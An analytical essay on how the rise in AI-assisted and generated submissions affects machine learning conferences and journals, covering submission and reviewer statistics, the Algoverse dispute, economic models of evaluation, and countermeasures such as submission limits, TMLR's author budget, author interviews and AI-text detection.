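Submitting many papers can produce more acceptances even when the acceptance rate is low. An author who submitted 25 papers and had 15% accepted would have almost four acceptances, despite being well below ICLR's overall rate of 27.4%. An author who submitted three papers at the overall rate would average 0.8. The chairs don't say how many acceptances the prolific authors typically had, so their figures are compatible with the strategy working quite well for someone judged by the number of papers they get accepted.

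These authors are weak evidence about generated papers, because large research groups often list their leader on every paper and the chairs don't say how many of the submissions came from AI systems. The figures also leave out anyone who submitted, say, 15 generated papers. But they do show that few people submitted very large numbers of papers to ICLR in 2026, so any damage from volume must have come mostly from many people submitting a few papers each.

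### The Algoverse papers

The best-known dispute about publication volume in machine learning concerns Kevin Zhu, then a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley. Landymore, citing The Guardian, reports in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that Zhu claimed 113 AI papers in 2025, 89 of them presented at that year's NeurIPS. Many of the co-authors were students at Algoverse, a company Zhu founded.

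Algoverse's *AI Research Program* costs $3,325, with scholarships for some who can't afford it. It runs online for 12 weeks, takes about five to ten hours a week, and admits high school students, undergraduates and working professionals. They work in teams of three or four, and a mentor helps at every stage, from finding an idea and writing the code to drafting and submitting the manuscript.

Most of the "89 papers at NeurIPS" were probably workshop papers, which would make the total less impressive than it sounds. Algoverse (2025) announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted "60 unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. The list below the announcement has 63 entries, but nine papers appear twice, which leaves 54 different titles. The entries are grouped under headings that appear to be workshop names, such as "Mechanistic Interpretability" and "Language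 Agents Workshop", and none is marked as a main track paper. The list predates the total of 89, so it can't show how many of those were workshop papers, but it accounts for a large share of them.

According to the announcement, NeurIPS is widely recognised as the most prestigious conference in the field, but the announcement doesn't distinguish its workshops from its main track. Researchers know the difference, and *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide to fellowships, tells readers that workshop papers do less for a career. A university admissions officer who reads "accepted at NeurIPS" on a high school student's application may not know this.

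Algoverse reports a success rate of 68% for its autumn 2024 teams (15 of 22) and 70% for its winter teams (14 of 20). The ICLR workshop where Sakana tested its system accepted a similar share of all submissions, 70%. Algoverse's rates are also per team rather than per submission, and a team that tried two venues with a 45% chance at each would have about a 70% chance of getting in somewhere.

Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He was also "fairly convinced" that the work was all "vibe coding", meaning that AI tools wrote the software. According to Landymore, Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers, but said the teams used ordinary tools such as spellcheckers and sometimes used language models to edit for clarity. Farid's doubts about Zhu's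 contribution are reasonable, because 113 papers a year is more than two a week. But none of these accounts shows that AI generated the papers, and 230 students with mentors could write 60 short papers without AI.

Zhu defended the business in the comments on the *Roadmap* guide, writing that the fee pays for mentoring and computing and that the programme helps students who have no access to a university laboratory. Zhu said its papers met the same standard as everyone else's and were a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions, and that higher standards at conferences and workshops would be welcome. Another commenter replied that Zhu was a co-author of 10 of the 223 papers (4.5%) at one NeurIPS workshop. These claims can both be true, since a number of papers too small to matter across the field can still be a noticeable share of one workshop.

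Each Algoverse team seems to have worked on only one or two papers. Zhu, the founder, had a large count because every team that listed Zhu as an author added a paper to it. Much the same can happen in a big university laboratory. *Prolific authors and why they're a problem*, a blog post from 2026, counts 361 authors with more than 100 papers in a year in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. If AI agents replaced the students, one person could build up a similar list without enrolling anyone.

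### What it costs the submitter

Someone who submits many papers may also have to review some. ICLR's reciprocal reviewing rule requires at least three reviews, which would take about nine hours if each takes three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume. At that rate, reviewers would spend about 280 hours on thirty submissions with three or so reviews each. Other people therefore do most of the reviewing that a volume strategy requires, which is one reason the strategy can benefit the submitter.

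ICLR's public record of rejections should deter authors who care about their reputation among people who check the record, but it does little to deter those who expect evaluators to read only their CVs. Authors can also save time by withdrawing a paper that scores badly and submitting it elsewhere. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers at ICLR 2025.

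Evaluators may also discount a long publication list. In the survey of economists described earlier, adding papers from lesser journals lowered the rating of a CV seen on its own. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a different reason why submitting many papers might help an unknown author less than expected. In its model, readers have limited time and can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They decide based on the author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's papers are correct.

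Suppose a correct result is worth 1 unit to a reader, a wrong one does 2 units of damage, and checking a paper takes attention worth 0.2 units. Readers then ignore authors with a reputation below 20%, trust those at 90% or above, and check everyone in between. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, so the attention needed to check one becomes more valuable. When it is worth 0.5 units, readers ignore everyone below 50% and trust everyone from 75% up. If writing took no effort, readers would check almost nothing, trusting authors with a reputation above about 67% and ignoring the rest.

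An unknown author could then publish many papers and have no readers, while an established one could publish just as many without anyone checking them. But authors in Kuhle's model also get a private benefit from each paper, such as a higher publication count when applying for jobs, whether or not anyone uses it, so even ignored authors write more as writing gets easier. The model takes reputations as given, so it can't be used to determine whether a newcomer could move from the ignored group to the trusted one by accumulating acceptances.

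## What has the rise in submissions done to conferences?

ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for its 2025 conference, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. The organisers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, cited these rounded figures when explaining their own new rules. Hiemstra (2026) also gives 60,000 and shares a post in which AI researcher Denny Zhou says ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier years combined. The last figure in the post's table, 55,972, is probably the running total through 2026, since ICLR counted only 19,525 submissions that year. The 2026 count excludes invalid submissions but the 2027 figure may include them, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

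NeurIPS grew more slowly until this year. Its main track went from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Raffel puts the 2026 figure at around 40,000. If that is right, submissions rose more in one year than in the previous five combined.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for language-processing conferences, received 10,518 submissions in its January 2026 cycle and 17,087 in May. Some cycles are busier than others, which may explain part of the rise. Submissions also rose at two theoretical computer science conferences, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, between their 2026 and 2027 editions.

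### More papers for each reviewer

The table compares the number of submissions with the number of people available to handle them. The figures come from ICLR (2026), the NeurIPS chairs, Kim and colleagues for ICML, and ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

| | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
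|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 | 823 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.90 | 1,634 | 11.9 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | about 17,000 | about 1.4 | – | – |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.22 | 1,415 | 7.4 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.61 | 1,424 | 12.0 |

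Each paper needs several reviews, so a reviewer's workload is a few times the ratio in the table. The ratio also understates the load because some listed reviewers never write a review. ICLR listed 21,674 reviewers in 2026, about 3,600 more than wrote reviews.

A conference can keep the workload down by recruiting. ICLR doubled its area chairs in 2026, so each one handled fewer papers than the year before. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to AAAI 2026 roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 while its programme committee tripled to 28,000, so the average load fell by about a third. ACL Rolling Review added almost no area chairs between January and May, and their load rose by more than half.

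Fast recruiting brings in less experienced people. ICLR had 823 area chairs in 2025 and 1,634 in 2026, so at least 811 of the 2026 chairs had not held the job there the year before. The NeurIPS chairs say they had to accept more self-nominated area chairs, and so had more first-timers. ACL Rolling Review lowered its qualifications for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more papers to review. Many authors were upset, especially those who had asked for a light load. The organisers apologised for the short notice but refused to reduce anyone's assignment, because they had no volunteers to take over. They acknowledged that the changes might make reviews worse.

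ICLR 2027 needs far more reviewing than any of these. If each of its 60,000 submissions gets three reviews, reviewers must write 180,000, more than twice as many as in 2026. The 2026 reviewers would have to write over eight reviews each. At three hours a review, the 180,000 reviews would take 540,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work, nearly all of it unpaid. Desk rejections will reduce the total, but they also take up organisers' time.

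Conferences may also become hard to run as meetings. If ICLR received 60,000 submissions, it would accept about 16,400 papers at its 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. That is more papers than were submitted in 2025, and well above the 9,954 people who attended in 2026, including those online. STOC's organisers also worry that speakers who generated their papers with AI won't be able to answer basic questions about them.

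### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Submissions were growing quickly before language models could write papers. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 67 submissions to ICLR in 2013, 490 in 2017 and 1,013 in 2018. In 2023, the last round with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release, ICLR received at least 4,833. Growth from 490 to 4,833 in six years is about 46% a year. At that pace, ICLR would have received about 15,000 submissions in 2026 and 22,000 in 2027.

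The figure for 2026 was not far above that trend, but the figure for 2027 was nearly three times as high. The field's growth could therefore explain most of the submissions in 2026 but only a minority in 2027. This comparison is rough, since a field may not keep growing at the same rate, with or without AI.

Authors also resubmit rejected papers. About 16,300 main track submissions did not get into NeurIPS in 2025. If the acceptance rate stayed the same in 2026, that number would have risen by 14,000, to about 30,000. Even if authors had sent all of the extra papers to ICLR, those papers would account for only about a third of ICLR's increase, and NeurIPS's own increase would still be unexplained.

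*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much LLMs raise a researcher's output. The team ran a text detector on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper the detector flagged. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that point with the output of similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (a biology server) and 59.8% more on SSRN (mostly social science).

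Output rose most among authors who probably had to write in a second language. The increase was between 43.0% and 89.3%, depending on the server, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 23.7% and 46.2% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the extra output came from faster writing, and that some of the growth in submissions comes from good researchers who used to lose time writing in English.

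Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. People may start using an LLM when they have several papers to finish, and someone who writes more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. The study also left out the core AI fields, to avoid confusing the effect of LLMs with that of the boom in AI research.

A 36.2% gain in output can't explain the rise in submissions at ICLR. If every author had started using an LLM after the 2026 conference and produced that many more papers, submissions would have risen from 19,525 to only about 26,600. But the study ended in June 2024, when models mostly helped with writing. Agents can now run the experiments too, so the effect on output may be much larger.

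Organisers disagree about what kind of papers make up the increase. The editors of ACL Rolling Review call it a "luxury problem" because their community writes more "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" than the system can handle. ICLR's chairs agree that much of the long-run growth in machine learning came before capable AI, and attribute it to a growing field with more newcomers than experts. But they also say that competition for jobs pushes both newcomers and established researchers to produce more papers with AI than anyone can review.

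They add that much of the recent rise in submissions to machine learning venues comes from papers with no author qualified to review. Such papers made up 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions, or roughly 3,900. Total submissions rose by 7,922 from 2025 to 2026, so these papers could account for at most half of the rise, even if there had been none in 2025. The chairs expected the share of such papers to be much higher in 2027.

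Other organisers have seen behaviour that seems to be in bad faith. ICLR reported possible cases in 2026 of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, and noted that LLMs make this easier. At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, reviewers often complained about spending time on low-effort generated papers. But its chairs also thought natural growth explained much of the increase in submissions, and did not try to separate this from the effect of LLMs.

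STOC's organisers describe another way AI could bring in weaker papers. Theorists normally don't submit work they know isn't good enough for STOC, but people from outside the field who generate a theory paper may not know how good it has to be.

The ACL editors gave no data on how authors had produced their papers, and they were writing to a community they had just upset. Still, their view is compatible with a large role for AI, since a careful researcher who uses an agent to finish four projects instead of two submits two extra papers in good faith. AI seems the most likely cause of most of the jump at ICLR between 2026 and 2027, because neither the earlier trend nor resubmission can account for it. That doesn't mean most of the extra papers were generated by AI and checked by nobody.

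### Does a heavier load make decisions worse?

Raffel described a loop in which more submissions lead to hurried reviewing and more random decisions, which encourage still more submissions. Recruiting inexperienced reviewers could also make decisions more random. Rejected papers that authors resubmit add to the load at the next conference.

Growth has increased workloads at some venues and brought inexperienced people into the review process at others, as the numbers above show. The evidence that this makes reviews worse is mostly testimony. The NeurIPS chairs say that growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because reviewers are less experienced and partly because the field now covers subjects from statistical physics to psychology. There may not be enough experts on a new topic. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising a score just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent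 or criticising the paper in private discussion with the area chair. They took this as a sign of fatigue.

The chairs run the review process and are well placed to notice when it is under strain, but they did not compare busy reviewers with less busy ones. A conference could make this comparison by randomly assigning two papers to some reviewers and six to others, then having area chairs rate the reviews without knowing each reviewer's load.

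Measurements of decisions don't support the loop, at least up to 2025. Committees in the two NeurIPS experiments disagreed about as much in 2021 as in 2014, and Huang's estimates for ICLR show no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ratings became less informative in 2027, but ICLR changed its rating scale that year. Conferences may have coped with growth until recently and may now be failing to, but nobody has shown this.

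Noisier decisions don't by themselves produce more rejections. If a conference accepts 27% of its papers, it rejects 73%, however well or badly it chooses. What can change is how many authors try again. If authors write N new papers each round, conferences accept a share a, and authors resubmit a share s of the rejected papers, total submissions settle at:

total = N ÷ (1 − s × (1 − a))

If authors submit 10,000 new papers, conferences accept 27% of submissions and half of the rejected papers are resubmitted each time, submissions total about 15,700. If authors come to see rejection as bad luck and resubmit 70%, the total rises to about 20,400. If they resubmitted every rejected paper until it was accepted, the total would be 37,000, or 3.7 times the number of new papers. That maximum rises if acceptance rates fall, as ICLR's did from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Resubmission can therefore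 add considerably to the effect of a rise in new papers, but it could triple submissions in a year on its own only if authors' behaviour changed very suddenly.

ICLR's chairs described a backlog of badly reviewed papers, as we would expect if poor reviews lead to resubmissions, but they don't say how large it is. ACL Rolling Review gives a more direct example of heavy workloads causing resubmissions. In May it let authors who had withdrawn their papers to avoid the extra reviewing submit them again in the next cycle without the usual penalty.

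### Polished writing as a sign of good research

Reviewers who are short of time look for shortcuts, and one used to be judging a paper by the quality of its writing. Someone who has worked on a problem for years can usually describe it precisely, so sophisticated prose was some evidence of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is.

They measured the complexity of a paper's writing by the length of its sentences and the number of syllables in its words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal for promotional language.

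They then repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, using reviewers' scores instead of publication, and again found the reversal. The ICLR result is more relevant to machine learning and avoids a weakness of the main analysis, in which a good paper posted in spring 2024 had little time to get published.

Complex prose is a bad sign in a paper that the reader knows is LLM-assisted. For a reader who can't tell which papers are LLM-assisted, this relationship and the opposite relationship in other papers partly cancel out. The study can't show why LLM-assisted papers with complex writing did worse. Kusumegi and colleagues think the language often disguises weak research, but some reviewers may have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the paper down for it.

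### Why evaluators may fall back on pedigree

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as writing becomes less informative, editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and university, though their study did not measure whether this is happening. Such a shift would be especially unfair to the researchers who gained most from LLMs, such as those who write in a second language. Anonymous review gives authors some protection at machine learning conferences, but hiring committees know who the candidates are. STOC has dropped anonymity for 2027, so its reviewers will know who wrote each paper.

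In September 2026 Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, of Stanford and Cornell, published a model that explains why even a fair-minded evaluator might do this. 冷眸 (2026) describes it in detail in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*. The model is about hiring in general, not academic hiring. A firm filling one job can see each applicant's work experience and application materials, but not how well they would suit the job. Experienced applicants are better suited on average. As applicants use more AI, the materials become a less reliable guide.

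The firm estimates each applicant's suitability by combining the two kinds of evidence:

estimate = k × (what the application suggests) + (1 − k) × (the average for people with that experience)

Here k is between 0 and 1, and it falls as applications become less reliable. In an invented example, experienced applicants average 1 and inexperienced ones average −1. An inexperienced applicant sends an excellent application worth 2, and an experienced one sends a mediocre application worth 0. When k is 0.8, the firm estimates the inexperienced applicant at 1.4 and the experienced one at 0.2. When k is 0.3, the estimates are −0.1 and 0.7. The order reverses because the firm has weaker evidence that this inexperienced applicant is unusually good, not because it is prejudiced against inexperienced applicants.

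In this model, inexperienced people who would suit the job lose the most, and experienced people who would suit it lose less. The average estimate for unsuitable people can rise because their poor applications count for less. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) likewise concludes from the model that the firm may reject inexperienced applicants who would have been good matches.

Examining an applicant properly also costs the firm money, so the firm does it only if the chance of a good match is at least the cost divided by what the match is worth to the firm. If an examination costs 20 and a good match is worth 50 to the firm, the chance must be at least 40%. But if the match is worth another 50 to the applicant, an examination is worthwhile for the two of them together when the chance is above 20%. The firm therefore won't examine a newcomer with a 30% chance, even though the expected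 benefit to both exceeds the cost.

These results depend on the assumption that AI makes applicants harder to assess. AI could also help firms check applications more cheaply, which would have the opposite effect. Experience in the model also isn't the same as pedigree. In academic hiring, its nearest equivalents would be a candidate's university, adviser and earlier positions, and papers would take the place of the application. If the comparison holds, the model supports siddevic's worry about researchers who have excellent papers but no famous adviser.

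Studies of freelance work suggest that written applications are losing their value. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI tool that wrote cover letters on Freelancer.com. Workers with access to the tool submitted letters that fit the job advertisement better and got more callbacks, and those who had written poor letters before improved the most. Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated that if freelancers' written proposals gave employers no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A cover letter is much easier to write than a research paper, even with AI, so we shouldn't expect effects of the same size in academia.

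*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models academic hiring. Applicants either study their field deeply or do shallow work with AI. The most talented publish many papers either way, but those with medium talent publish many only if they use AI, because deep study takes up their time. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are highly talented and study deeply, 50 have medium talent and use AI, and 30 have few papers. Then 70 applicants have long publication lists, but only 20 of those 70 (29%) understand their field.

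The problem gets worse if a committee values papers so much that it would hire someone for a long publication list alone. The model then has only one stable outcome, in which the committee hires everyone with many papers and no applicant studies deeply. Talented applicants could understand their field and publish just as much, but understanding takes effort and would not improve their chances of being hired.

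## Which conference rules deter or catch generated submissions?

To keep out generated papers, conferences, journals and arXiv have tried limiting the number of submissions, checking prose with AI-text detectors, and using videos and interviews to test whether authors understand their own work. Some venues also publish the names of everyone who submits, hoping that people won't want their names on a bad paper.

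We know much more about the rules than about their effects. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found that venues had documented their new policies well, but researchers had rarely studied how authors adapted to them. They warn that adopting a rule does not show that it deters anyone. Many of the rules date from 2026, so for most we can only infer their expected effects and look for early signs.

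### Limits on the number of papers

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, at most one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. STOC limits authors to five papers.

In the earlier example, a researcher had thirty generated papers, each with an 8% chance of acceptance. The table applies the same binomial formula to smaller numbers of papers.

| Papers submitted | Expected acceptances | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
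|---|---|---|---|
| 30 generated (no limit) | 2.4 | 92% | 43% |
| 20 generated (ICLR's limit) | 1.6 | 81% | 21% |
| 5 generated (STOC's limit) | 0.4 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 1 generated (ICLR's limit without a qualified reviewer) | 0.08 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 careful, at 40% each | 1.2 | 78% | 6% |

An author limited to 20 submissions still gets more acceptances on average from generated papers than from three careful ones, but an author limited to five gets only a third as many. To match the three careful papers, each of the five generated papers would need a 24% chance of acceptance, so the author would have to choose the best ones and improve them. A tight limit therefore encourages authors to submit better papers, even if it can't identify generated ones.

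But each limit applies to only one conference. An author who sent five different papers to each of six conferences with the same limit would be back to thirty papers and a 43% chance of three acceptances. Per-author limits also do little about growth in submissions from many people submitting a few papers each.

ICLR's chairs say that 20 is not a reasonable number of papers and that they could have defended a much lower limit. But they worried about junior researchers in large groups, who can't always control which papers their supervisor expects to be an author on. If the supervisor reaches the limit, a student's only paper may be the one that gets dropped. Few authors exceeded 20 submissions in 2026, so the limit can't have affected many people directly.

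The other ICLR limit affects more papers, though still a small share. About 8% of ICLR 2026 submissions, or roughly 1,560 papers, had no qualified reviewer among their authors and came from people with more than one such paper. The rule would have removed fewer than that, because authors could have kept one paper each. ICLR's submissions still tripled the following year with both limits in place, but they might have risen further without them.

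Authors can get around the second limit through the gift authorships described earlier, though the 20-paper limit prevents anyone from lending their name to more than 20 submissions. A paper with a qualified author must also supply a reviewer, so gift authorship at least produces some reviewing. Honest newcomers can't get around the rule as easily. The chairs acknowledge that it may hold back junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit, and established scientists from other fields who have published outside ICLR's list of recognised venues.

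When authors exceed a submission limit, the organisers must also decide which papers to reject. Suppose two people each have 21 submissions at a conference with a limit of 20, and they wrote one of those papers together. Rejecting the joint paper brings both authors within the limit, while rejecting one of each author's other papers removes two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes an optimisation method for choosing rejections that keeps as many papers as possible. In tests on 11 years of ICLR data, the method avoided up to 19% of desk rejections, but it doesn't factor in the quality of the papers.

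### TMLR's annual budget

A fixed limit counts a paper the same whether it has one author or nine. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) argues this is unfair to people who collaborate, since each is responsible for only part of the reviewing a joint paper needs. Splitting each paper's count equally among its authors would be easy to exploit, however, because a sole author could submit twice as many papers by adding one name to each.

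TMLR uses a compromise that Shah devised. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, each author has a budget of 2 for the year. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them:

cost = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

The journal chooses *p* so that someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine a year. Each nine-author paper must then count as 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22, which makes *p* about 0.54.

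| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A student who submits one solo paper and two papers with two co-authors has used 1 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.9 of their budget. The remaining 0.1 isn't enough even for a nine-author paper, so the student must wait until the next year. Every author needs enough budget, so a supervisor who has run out can block a student's paper here too. Desk-rejected papers still use budget. Reviewers and action editors (TMLR's equivalent of area chairs) get twice as much budget. Anyone who opens duplicate accounts to get more could receive a lifetime ban.

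Authors can still gain credit by adding names to their papers. Shah uses a model in which the first author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of the credit equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a). An author who submits two solo papers gets 2 units of credit. If the author instead adds eight names to each paper and submits nine papers, they get 9 ÷ 2.83, or about 3.2. Shah shows that this padding can't increase a first author's credit when *p* is 1, but it can when *p* is lower, as it is at TMLR. A committee that only counts papers would count nine instead of two.

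The eight extra people do use up their own submission allowances. Nine people who each write alone can submit 18 papers in total, but only nine if every paper lists all of them. Padding the author list therefore can't raise the group's total above what it could have submitted anyway. But if the other eight had no papers of their own, reviewers would get nine papers from one productive author instead of two.

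TMLR had good reason to target solo authors. *AI代写论文露馅？*, an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 (2026), says that TMLR's submissions tripled and its solo submissions grew thirteenfold in the year before the announcement. One person had submitted five papers in a day. The budget took effect on 1 July, and Shah described it as helpful in September, but the report gives no figures comparing submissions before and after.

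### Putting authors' names on what they submit

Publishing authors' names does little harm to honest authors and requires no extra reviewing. ICLR publishes the names for every submission after it makes its decisions, including rejected and withdrawn papers. STOC 2027 goes further by showing reviewers the names from the start and posting all submissions publicly. The organisers hope that authors will submit complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Because the papers aren't confidential, reviewers can also use language models to check them.

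STOC's version has a larger drawback, because reviewers who can see names may favour famous authors, as they did in the WSDM experiment. ICLR avoids this by revealing names only after review. ICLR's rule may also embarrass a careful student whose first paper is rejected, although a single rejection means little when two committees so often disagree.

Public submissions let outsiders catch what reviewers might miss. Shah could search ICLR 2027 papers for notes calling their results placeholders because anyone could download the papers. The conference would eventually publish authors' names, but that prospect hadn't made the authors who left those notes check their tables. They may not have known about the policy, or may have expected nobody to look.

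STOC also requires a video in which at least one author explains the paper. It needn't be polished, and the organisers won't publish it. Reviewers may watch it if they suspect that an AI system wrote a paper its authors don't understand. Making a short video takes little work for an author who understands the paper, but it is a fairly weak test because an author can read out a chatbot's script and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions.

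STOC's organisers call all of these rules experiments. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, and perhaps many more without the new policies. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665. Submissions still doubled, and with no comparable conference run under the old rules, we can't tell how many more there would have been without the policies.

### Questioning the authors

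Shah could ask follow-up questions in the August 2026 TMLR interviews. According to 机器之心, one of the ten papers was withdrawn by its authors, another author was too busy to talk, and a third made an appointment but didn't appear. Shah met the other seven papers' authors, who included students, a university teacher and independent researchers.

Shah asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, and then more technical ones about its results and experiments. Only one paper's authors answered everything. For three papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. Three solo authors couldn't answer the basic questions. Two of them later emailed written answers, which Pangram classified as 100% AI. Another author, while explaining an analysis, unintentionally described p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis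 until its result looks statistically significant.

The paper whose authors answered every question had a major error in one of its main results. They admitted the mistake, and TMLR rejected the paper but allowed them to resubmit a corrected version. Authors can evidently understand their paper and still get it wrong, so an interview can't replace a review. Shah also used a language model to help read the papers, and objected to authors being unable to answer for the result, not to their using AI.

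The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or about three hours each. A full review is assumed to take as long, so interviewing every paper's authors would add roughly one reviewer's work per paper. From January 2027, TMLR will instead use an automated system to interview authors about selected papers, and they must take part before those papers can go to full review.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype of that system. Shah is one of the researchers, so the journal is adopting a tool that one of its editors helped to design. An author uploads a paper and describes their contribution, and a language model generates questions about that part of the work. Some are multiple-choice and cover details in the paper. Others ask the author to explain an unstated reason for a design choice, define a concept the paper takes for granted, or describe a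 realistic situation in which the method would fail.

The team recruited 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students. Each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper received the day before, with up to 15 minutes for each set. A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time (AUC 0.90). Scores on unfamiliar papers did not differ significantly between people who worked in the paper's field and people who didn't, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

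The multiple-choice questions were almost useless, with an AUC of about 0.6, because people could look up the answers in the PDF. Without them, the AUC rose to 0.93. One participant asked an AI system to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand but still scored only 1.3 out of 100 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

That is encouraging, but the study didn't test the people TMLR wants to catch. Its participants weren't told the system's exact purpose and had nothing to gain from a high score on someone else's paper, whereas an author who wanted a generated paper published could study it for weeks. Payan and colleagues would partly welcome this, since they want authors to study the papers they submit. Someone who prepared well enough to pass could take at least some responsibility for the claims, even if an AI system had done the research. But as the researchers point out, a knowledgeable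 author can still invent data.

Honest authors may also fail. A co-author may get questions about a part someone else wrote, and participants complained about rigid grading. One objected that the marking scheme had rejected their answer about something they had designed themselves. 机器之心 reports a minimum error rate of about 20%. As an invented example, suppose the system wrongly fails 20% of people who understand their papers and wrongly passes 20% of people who don't. If 800 of 1,000 authors understand their papers, the system fails 160 of them and 160 of the other 200, so half the people it fails understand their papers.

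The errors matter less if editors first select papers that look suspicious, as TMLR plans to do. If only half of 1,000 selected authors understood their papers, the system would fail 100 of the 500 who did and 400 of the 500 who didn't, so one in five failures would be a mistake. Payan and colleagues say that a failed test should not by itself prove a violation, and many participants wanted a human to oversee decisions and hear appeals. Timed tests in English may also disadvantage non-native speakers and disabled researchers. Supervising the test makes cheating harder but raises cost and privacy concerns.

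TMLR will also require each author to write a sentence or two about how the paper fits their broader research plans, and will publish the answers. The editors hope this will encourage larger projects instead of one paper after another. The requirement is easy to meet, whether authors write the answers themselves or have a chatbot do it.

### Rejecting papers because of their prose

The 2026 NeurIPS position paper track has made the most aggressive use of a detector so far. It allowed AI in the research but limited AI changes to the text to copy-editing and similar small edits. The chairs used the detector Pangram to desk reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions.

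The threshold depended on what else the chairs knew. They rejected 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text. Another 79 had at least 80% flagged and further grounds for suspicion, such as an author with several solo submissions or another desk rejection. The last 22 had at least 50% flagged, and their authors had denied using AI or left out the required declaration. Someone who admitted using AI could have a higher score without being rejected, which gives authors a reason to be honest. Authors could not normally appeal any of the 178 rejections.

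Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without other grounds for suspicion. Their authors had until 15 June, about two weeks, to prove that they had followed the rule. They had to provide an online version history that included a version from before they used AI, one from just after the largest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. Authors could stage a version history, and those who had followed the rule might have found it difficult to prove if they had worked in separate files or deleted old drafts, although the chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence.

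In the chairs' tests on ten passages, Pangram also flagged none where a model had written 20% or less of the text, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional mistakes. An 80% threshold offers some protection against scattered false flags, but less if they cluster in the same papers.

Part of the dispute is about the rule rather than the detection software. Suppose a researcher writes a paper in poor English and has a chatbot rewrite every sentence without changing the argument. Pangram may correctly flag the prose as machine-written, while the author reasonably feels that the work is their own. The chairs listed heavy line editing and translation as borderline cases. They admitted that authors who break the rule often can't be distinguished from those who use AI extensively but believe they do so responsibly. They placed the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research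 community shouldn't have to do the work of drawing finer distinctions.

Some editors would prefer to judge a paper by its quality and ignore who or what wrote it. Munger (2026), who edits a journal outside machine learning, takes this position in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*. Over two months, three journals asked Munger to review papers that appeared to be substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. When Munger complained, the editors said they would do nothing. Munger was relying on personal judgment of the prose, but if that judgment was right, these journals left their disclosure rules unenforced, and the rules mainly burden the people who obey them.

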